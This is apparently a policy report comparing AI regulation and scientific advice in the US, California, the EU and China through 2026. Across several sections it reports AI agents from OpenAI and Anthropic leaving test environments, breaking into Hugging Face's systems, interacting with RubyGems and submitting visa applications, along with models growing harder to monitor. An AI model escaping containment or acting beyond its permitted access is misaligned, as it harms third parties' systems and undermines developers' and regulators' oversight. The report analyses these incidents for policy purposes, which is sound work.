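By 3 August the administration had finished the voluntary framework that the order called for. An official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry partners the next day. On 10 September CBS News reported that it was still not public.

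Companies could therefore see terms that most outside researchers could not. This further reduced openness after the administration had largely stopped CAISI from publishing its test results. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked in a coalition letter for the framework's release, partly so that Congress could use it when writing safety rules into law.

The reasons for classifying the tests do not apply to the whole framework. Without disclosing the tests, officials could publish how long a review lasts and what happens when they find a serious problem. Until they do, outsiders can see that the government has adopted a voluntary measure (step four on the five-step scale) but cannot tell whether anyone follows it.

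### The summer's incidents

Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The incidents gave officials evidence of agents doing things their developers had not intended, whereas Anthropic's April warning about Mythos had concerned what people could do with a powerful hacking tool.

At the start of September, a House Intelligence Committee report warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The comparison fits in one respect, because the *International AI Safety Report* had already warned that tests may not predict how models behave in use.

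### The company accord

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of large technology companies at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence", agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are to include external ones and that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

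Researchers had long called for outside audits, so the accord matches some of their advice, but the companies had their own reasons to want it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the meeting that the public needed confidence in the technology. Voluntary audits could help provide it, and might also make binding rules seem less necessary.

The accord came after the incidents and about five weeks before the midterm elections. Either the incidents or the elections could have prompted it, and both may have contributed, since the incidents gave voters a new reason to worry about AI. No evidence as specific as the reporting on Sacks connects the accord to a particular cause.

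### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to work out what the federal government should do about AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead it with him, and its members include the vice-president, the Treasury secretary and Sacks (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would need agencies with legal powers, or new legislation, to impose anything.

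The incidents clearly shaped the Super Intelligence Force's early work. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. This would be an evidence-seeking policy, similar to what the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for at the UN Security Council in September.

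But the task force may leave much of the work to industry. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Companies know their systems best and could write technical standards quickly. But they would also be setting the standards by which others judge them, which is a more serious version of the problem Liu found at the NSA.

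### The report from the president's science advisers

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

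PCAST is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The June order dealt only with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Adding model control makes sense after a summer in which developers lost control of some of their agents. It also brings the government's questions closer to those that independent scientists had been asking for years. The PCAST report had apparently not come out by early December 2026.

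Commissioning it could be a way to delay. The *International AI Safety Report* had already reviewed all three subjects, and in September the UN panel had published a brief on loss of control. The government could have started from those if it wanted to act quickly. But the administration distrusts international bodies, and officials may accept a finding from their own advisers that they would ignore from the UN. American advisers could also use classified material and unpublished company records, if the government lets them see both.

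The president appoints PCAST's members, so its report would not be independent of government in the way the international assessments are. Whether the force waits for the findings before making its recommendations, and whether it publishes them, will better show how seriously it takes the science.

### Congress

Only Congress could turn most of these voluntary arrangements into general legal duties. In July the Congressional Research Service pointed members to two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 sets out security testing and transparency rules for frontier models. The civil rights bill predates both the Mythos announcement and the summer's incidents, so neither could have prompted it.

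The FRONTIER AI Act, which covers outside assessments of developers, followed in July. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law. The most drastic proposal came in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to a November article in the magazine Reason. It has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

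## How did an expert report become law in California?

California passed a binding law on frontier models while Congress was still considering bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53. Parts of SB 53 follow the experts' report closely. Industry objections and the governor's preferences better explain the rest.

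### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to issue guidance and update the rules. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), a developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

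Scientists disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation.

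In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It also applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wrote that California might need its own law, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

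Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked evidence. Newsom's point about size was reasonable, but the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The threshold was therefore probably not his decisive objection, though he may have minded a crude threshold less when it triggered disclosure rather than heavy penalties.

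### The working group

Newsom commissioned the kind of evidence he had called for. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state produce a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers.

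So the governor had chosen a critic of SB 1047 as one of the three leaders, which might have biased the result. But the scholars wrote in a personal capacity, and Bengio was one of the reviewers of their draft.

They published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. In response, the writers added new evidence of risk, strengthened their criticism of computing thresholds and discussed protection for whistleblowers who are not employees. They summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so readers cannot easily tell whose objections changed the text. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025 and takes no position on any particular bill.

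### What the experts recommended

The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should use their expertise, but outsiders should be able to check the developers' claims.

The experts wanted developers to disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models in use. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects. Developers cannot find every flaw themselves, and their terms of service often forbid independent testing, so the experts also wanted a legal safe harbor for independent researchers who test models.

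Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. But a company could violate its own safety policy and release a dangerous model without breaking any law, so the experts suggested protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks. They said the protections could also cover contractors, but noted that this would cost companies more.

The expert report proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It recommended that the state start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, so that trivial reports do not bury the important ones, and revise the list as it learns. It warned against basing regulatory thresholds on computing power alone, and advised against using general measures of company size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

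### The evidence behind the advice

The experts relied on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for the state of the science. They advised officials to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow. By June they judged that evidence had grown, even since their March draft, that models might escape human control or help novices make weapons. Much of this evidence came from safety documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The experts' own report, though independent, therefore depended partly on what developers had chosen to disclose, and this reliance was one of the problems it proposed to fix.

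The experts also drew on history, because nobody had yet observed the worst harms they were considering. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had known about the internet's security weaknesses for years, but by the time it became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change. Tobacco companies hid their own research on the dangers of smoking, and oil companies publicly cast doubt on global warming while their scientists predicted it fairly accurately. The experts cited rules on seat belts, buildings and pesticides as examples of regulation that had improved safety without ruining an industry.

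Some commenters objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, publish safety reports voluntarily. Others pointed out that the experts had chosen mostly successful policies and few failed ones. The second objection is more serious, because cases chosen this way cannot show how often early regulation is wasteful. The tobacco and oil cases support making companies disclose what they know, but they are much less useful for deciding when a state should block a product.

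### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first proposed whistleblower protections and a public computing centre for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credits the report for the new provisions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

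| Subject | The experts' advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security practices | Disclose them publicly | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risks with each new model | Adopted |
| Training data and effects in use | Disclose more about both | No such duty, though a 2024 state law covers training data | Left out |
| Outside evaluation | Encourage independent testing and protect researchers | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators; no audits or protection for researchers | Weakened |
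| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors, and reports of risks that break no law | Protects reports of catastrophic risk, but only by employees who work on safety incidents | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Developers report within 15 days; the public may also report | Adopted |
| Thresholds | Avoid relying on computing power alone or on company size; review regularly | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year; yearly advice on changes | Weakened |

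In early September, legislators weakened several provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and protection for contractors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Finally, they dropped the attorney general's proposed power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will instead advise the legislature each year.

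SB 53 still goes beyond disclosure in one respect, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer decides what to commit to in the framework, and may later change it if it publishes a justification.

### How much of the law came from the report?

Wiener's new provisions followed the report within weeks, which suggests that it mattered. Some details of the law also match the report. The experts proposed combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from others, and the law lets members of the public report incidents. The experts also warned about the risks of models that companies use internally before release, and large developers must now regularly send the state summaries of those risks.

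However, Wiener had already proposed safety protocols and whistleblower protections in SB 1047, so he did not get those ideas from the report. New York's legislators were working on a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, while California's experts were still writing. The version that New York's legislature first passed required safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. It protected contractors as well as employees, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it did not require a transparency report for each model or an internal channel for reporting concerns. California's experts had recommended both, according to the Assembly committee.

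The comparison suggests that legislators could have reached the basic design without the final report, and that the report added some of the details. But New York's legislators could have read the March draft or borrowed from SB 1047, so the comparison is not conclusive. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 written by a group that includes several of the report's contributors, counts New York and Illinois among the states that SB 53 inspired. Illinois also requires the annual audits that California dropped.

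Developers' existing practices made the bill easier to pass. Anthropic supported it, writing that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Three business groups that wanted further changes, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited the report's warning about company size to argue that the bill ignored the governor's own experts. They were right on that point, but citing the report also gave scientific authority to the rest of their campaign for a narrower law.

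Newsom's veto probably did the most to determine what kind of law was possible. Wiener said he had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. After the veto, there was little point in sending Newsom another ban on releasing dangerous models. The report offered legislators a milder approach, and Newsom could hardly dismiss advice he had commissioned. The report's use was instrumental, because its advice changed the text of a law, but also partly symbolic, because it helped Newsom and Wiener justify a compromise they both needed.

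### The law's first test

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When Newsom signed it, analysts thought only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the computing threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek's models fell below it, even though US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models.

The first major test of SB 53 came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a hearing in August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other category covers models that deceive their developers, but excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. OpenAI's agents had hurt nobody, and they had escaped during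 an evaluation of their hacking skills.

The July version of the bill might have covered the break-in, because Wiener listed major cyberattacks and loss of control among the incidents developers would have to report. Legislators later limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The experts are partly responsible for the gap, since they had recommended a narrow start. But they had also pointed out that other industries learn from reports of near misses, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of them.

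Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but only people with inside access can find out whether the company follows it. METR and Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI's agents because the company gave them access. They were limited to 18 days of activity and agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

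An auditor with legal powers might have learned more. But the audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so keeping them would have made no difference in 2026. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That seems plausible, though neither audits nor safety protocols could have guaranteed that OpenAI would find the software flaw its agents used.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the break-in. Until he or a court acts on a breach of the law, SB 53 remains at step four of the five-step scale, adopted but not yet enforced. From January 2027, state agencies must send the legislature yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymous, so they may reveal a pattern of problems but not which company caused them.

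### Too weak or too early?

Critics who think the law is too weak point to what legislators removed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), focuses on the narrower protection for employees. Outside testers may be the first to notice that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 does not protect them if they speak up. After the break-in, even OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger law.

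Other critics think California asked for too much before it knew what would help. The business groups argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, warns that the regular risk summaries could become a formality, and that the computing threshold will miss powerful models trained with less computing power.

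The events of 2026 made it harder to argue that loss of control was hypothetical, though they did not show that a model could cause mass deaths. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants federal regulation instead. SB 53 is mainly meant to gather evidence, and for that purpose its failure to require a report on the Hugging Face break-in is a more serious flaw than its small fines.

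California's legislators are already trying to go further. In September 2026 they set up a voluntary scheme for outside verification, and on 7 December they introduced several stricter bills. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would build on SB 53 and bring it "closer to what it should have been". Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the computing power that developers can spend on AI research. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker presented it jointly with Bonta. The break-ins are a more likely reason for this change than any new expert report.

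### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could undo much of this work by overriding, or "preempting", state law. In the summer of 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill, the draft Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported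 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and a new Congress was due to meet on 3 January.

There is a good case for a single national standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, and developers must follow each of them. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would have preferred federal rules. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict.

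Congress might replace state laws with a weaker federal one. California's experts had described how weak federal tobacco rules overrode states that wanted to do more. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would preserve the experts' central idea, that developers should disclose serious risks. But if it passed in 2027, it could prevent California from correcting its incident rules just as the first yearly summaries began to show how well those rules were working.

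## How do the European Union and China build scientific advice into their AI rules?

The European Union has given scientists a lasting role in its AI law, whereas California asked its experts for one report, and legislators could then drop the parts they disliked. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's detailed rules for general-purpose models, and a standing panel can warn the regulator about a dangerous model. Chinese scientists advise the country's top leaders in person, but outsiders learn little about what they say or what results from their advice.

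### How experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risks. The European Commission can also designate other models.

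The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance some other way.

In autumn 2024 the Commission chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, with Yoshua Bengio in charge of technical measures against risk. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers, campaigners and public bodies took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

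The open letter of March 2024 proposed a legal safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI models, and the Code included one about 16 months later. Signatories promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately accessing confidential user data.

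The link between the research and the Code is unusually clear. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the academic paper that accompanied the letter, was a vice-chair of the drafting process, though he worked on transparency rather than safety. He was also a lead writer of California's expert report, which recommended the same protection, but the state's legislators left it out. The Code's version is limited because developers set the criteria for which evaluators get free access.

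Signatories must also have independent evaluators test a model as part of their risk assessment. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules, held a workshop on that question and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

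The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six in the first draft to four in the final Code. The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final Code moved discrimination to a group of risks that developers consider case by case, and made automated AI research one of the capabilities they check when assessing other risks. The final list is closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers than to those of researchers who study harm to people's rights.

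Some of the Code comes from outside AI research. Signatories must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these duties to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The Commission published this guidance, with a checklist for companies, 15 months after the Code, which suggests the Code's wording alone had not made clear what companies should do.

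### Who sits on the scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. In June 2025, the Commission invited applications from people with a PhD or equivalent experience. It appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, two months before it could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Members serve for two years and may be reappointed.

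The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing members of the EU's scientific panel on AI. Each EU country should have between one and three members if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Members from elsewhere include Americans, Canadians and one Chinese national.

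Members may not work for AI providers or hold conflicting contracts with them. They must also declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising them, including relevant interests of close family. These declarations are public, unlike those of the UN panel.

The ban covers an expert's own contracts but not expressly those of the expert's employer. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. People with this experience know better than most what a company's tests can miss, so the panel would lose expertise without them. Public declarations are a reasonable compromise if they describe such connections fully.

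The panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and, after consulting the chair, decides who works on each task. Members can still start work on their own initiative, including on a formal warning.

Four members, including Bengio, had helped lead the drafting of the Code. Bengio now advises on enforcing the rules he helped write, and he also leads both international assessments.

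### What a qualified alert requires of the Commission

The panel's main formal power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules. More than half of the members must vote for the alert, which must include facts and reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes.

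The AI Office must make a decision after an alert, but it does not have to act. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 90* states that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and the AI Office can close the alert without taking any measures. The two-week period begins only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay this by asking for more information.

Another weakness of the procedure is that the implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, and does not expressly require anyone to publish the alert. A majority of the panel could therefore warn that a model was dangerous and never learn why the AI Office had done nothing. By contrast, if at least a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, and the AI Office must state its reasons if it refuses.

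Even so, an alert would make it harder for officials to do nothing. They would face a deadline, and if the model later caused harm, they would struggle to justify ignoring a written warning from most of the experts they had appointed. British ministers face no such deadline when the AI Security Institute warns them about a model.

The Commission had not announced any alert from the panel by late November 2026. Neither its page about the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions one. The panel could have issued an alert that was not made public, but it was still new. Its members first met in person on 23 November, when they were still deciding the scope of their first projects on subjects such as evaluations and cyber risk.

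So far the panel has had more influence through ordinary advice. On 9 October it held a special meeting on the summer's loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The last topic is close to automated AI research, which the Code's drafters had removed from their list of separate risks.

After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.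 The panel had discussed that subject in October, so it may have influenced the question.

This was instrumental use of scientific advice, because the scientists' questions became part of an enforcement step. But the Commission looked into the companies because of the incidents, not because of the panel. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that on the day of the special meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She had apparently decided that larger issue before the panel had much chance to advise her.

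### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, run its own evaluations and order corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or make the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

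The UK's institute lacks these powers, but the EU has had difficulty finding enough people to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. By October, the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

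The AI Office sent its first requests for information by September, asking developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office reportedly found them insufficient and used its formal powers (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The rules on frontier models are therefore at step four of the five-step scale and approaching step five. The Commission has started to check compliance but has not yet issued an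 order or a fine for a breach.

The inquiries have already exposed a problem with incident reporting. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted OpenAI never submitted the report the AI Act required. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the later break-in at Hugging Face was also reportable under EU law. A California official said the break-in fell short of that state's reporting threshold. Herbosch, who sits on the scientific panel, warns that future incidents may fall outside the EU's rules too.

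### Does the AI Act cover testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to the break-ins. The break-ins took place during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Gori thinks it is not settled how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model that reaches real systems.

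The Commission argues that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into another company's computers affects the real world, but this exclusion may not apply because the developers had not planned for their agents to get out. The exemption would matter less if a model was already on sale when the company tested it.

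The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a developer who starts managing risks on release day cannot prevent an escape during testing. But the companies would have a serious argument from the law's wording, and a court may have to decide. If they won, the EU would have strong powers over released models but little control over models before release, when these incidents occurred.

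Even if the Commission won, its strongest measures might not help much. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a developer ordered to withdraw a model could say it had already shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators consider limiting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problems. That would suit the incidents better than a ban on sales.

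The AI Office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. That capacity matters for the requests for information because the companies under inquiry are also the main source of evidence.

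### The parts of the Act that the EU postponed

The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models but postponed rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems will now have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them only from 2 December 2027.

The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards. Without those standards, it argued, companies and public authorities would face much higher costs and innovation would slow. This argument is about whether businesses are ready and does not rely on new evidence that the systems are safer than legislators had thought.

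The delay has nevertheless changed which science the EU acts on first. The Commission can already fine a developer for mismanaging the risk of losing control of a model, but job applicants must wait longer for the Act to protect them from unfair hiring software. Older EU laws against discrimination still apply.

### How scientific advice reaches China's leaders

China's most prominent scientific advisers are academicians, the members of its national academies of science and engineering. A few of them lecture at the regular study sessions of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. Few scientists elsewhere address all of a country's most powerful politicians at once. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke to the Politburo about AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025.

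State media reported who had lectured and summarised President Xi Jinping's remarks, but did not publish the lectures. In 2025 Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for faster work on laws, and for systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Zheng may have encouraged this, but cannot have introduced the subject, because the party's leadership had already called for an AI safety oversight system in July 2024.

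Chinese ministries have their own expert committees. In 2019, one under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published principles for AI governance that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Researchers also help to write technical standards. They work with officials and companies on TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which is the main standards body for AI safety.

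State-backed laboratories also supply evidence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested leading Chinese and foreign models against it. None crossed the "red lines" that marked unacceptable risk, although some reached a lower warning level. Chinese officials therefore did not have to depend on Western assessments of frontier risks.

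### Frontier risks in Chinese policy documents

In February 2024 TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services. They dealt mostly with training data and prohibited content. But they also advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of generative AI in making malware and biological or chemical weapons.

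TC260 gave these dangers more space that September in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which set out the risks of AI and possible responses. The risks included AI one day acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and covered open-weight models in more detail. It also proposed grading risks by how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it.

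Scientists were discussing similar ideas at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers that began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, agreed on red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers.

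TC260's framework, published six months later, resembles this list. But the committee had named several of the same dangers before the Beijing meeting, so the meeting cannot have been the original source of those. Chinese participants may have carried ideas from the dialogues to officials or from officials to the dialogues, and both groups could read the same research. The resemblance shows that Chinese officials and Western safety researchers shared some concerns, but it doesn't show who influenced whom.

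The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. The US–China deal on AI incidents in the autumn of 2026 met a small part of that request, though the two governments probably had other reasons for making it.

China also needed a body to deal with other countries' testing institutes. In February 2025 several institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their joint counterpart to those institutes. It began as a network of existing organisations with no power to regulate. Its influence depends on its members' government contacts, which are considerable but hard to observe.

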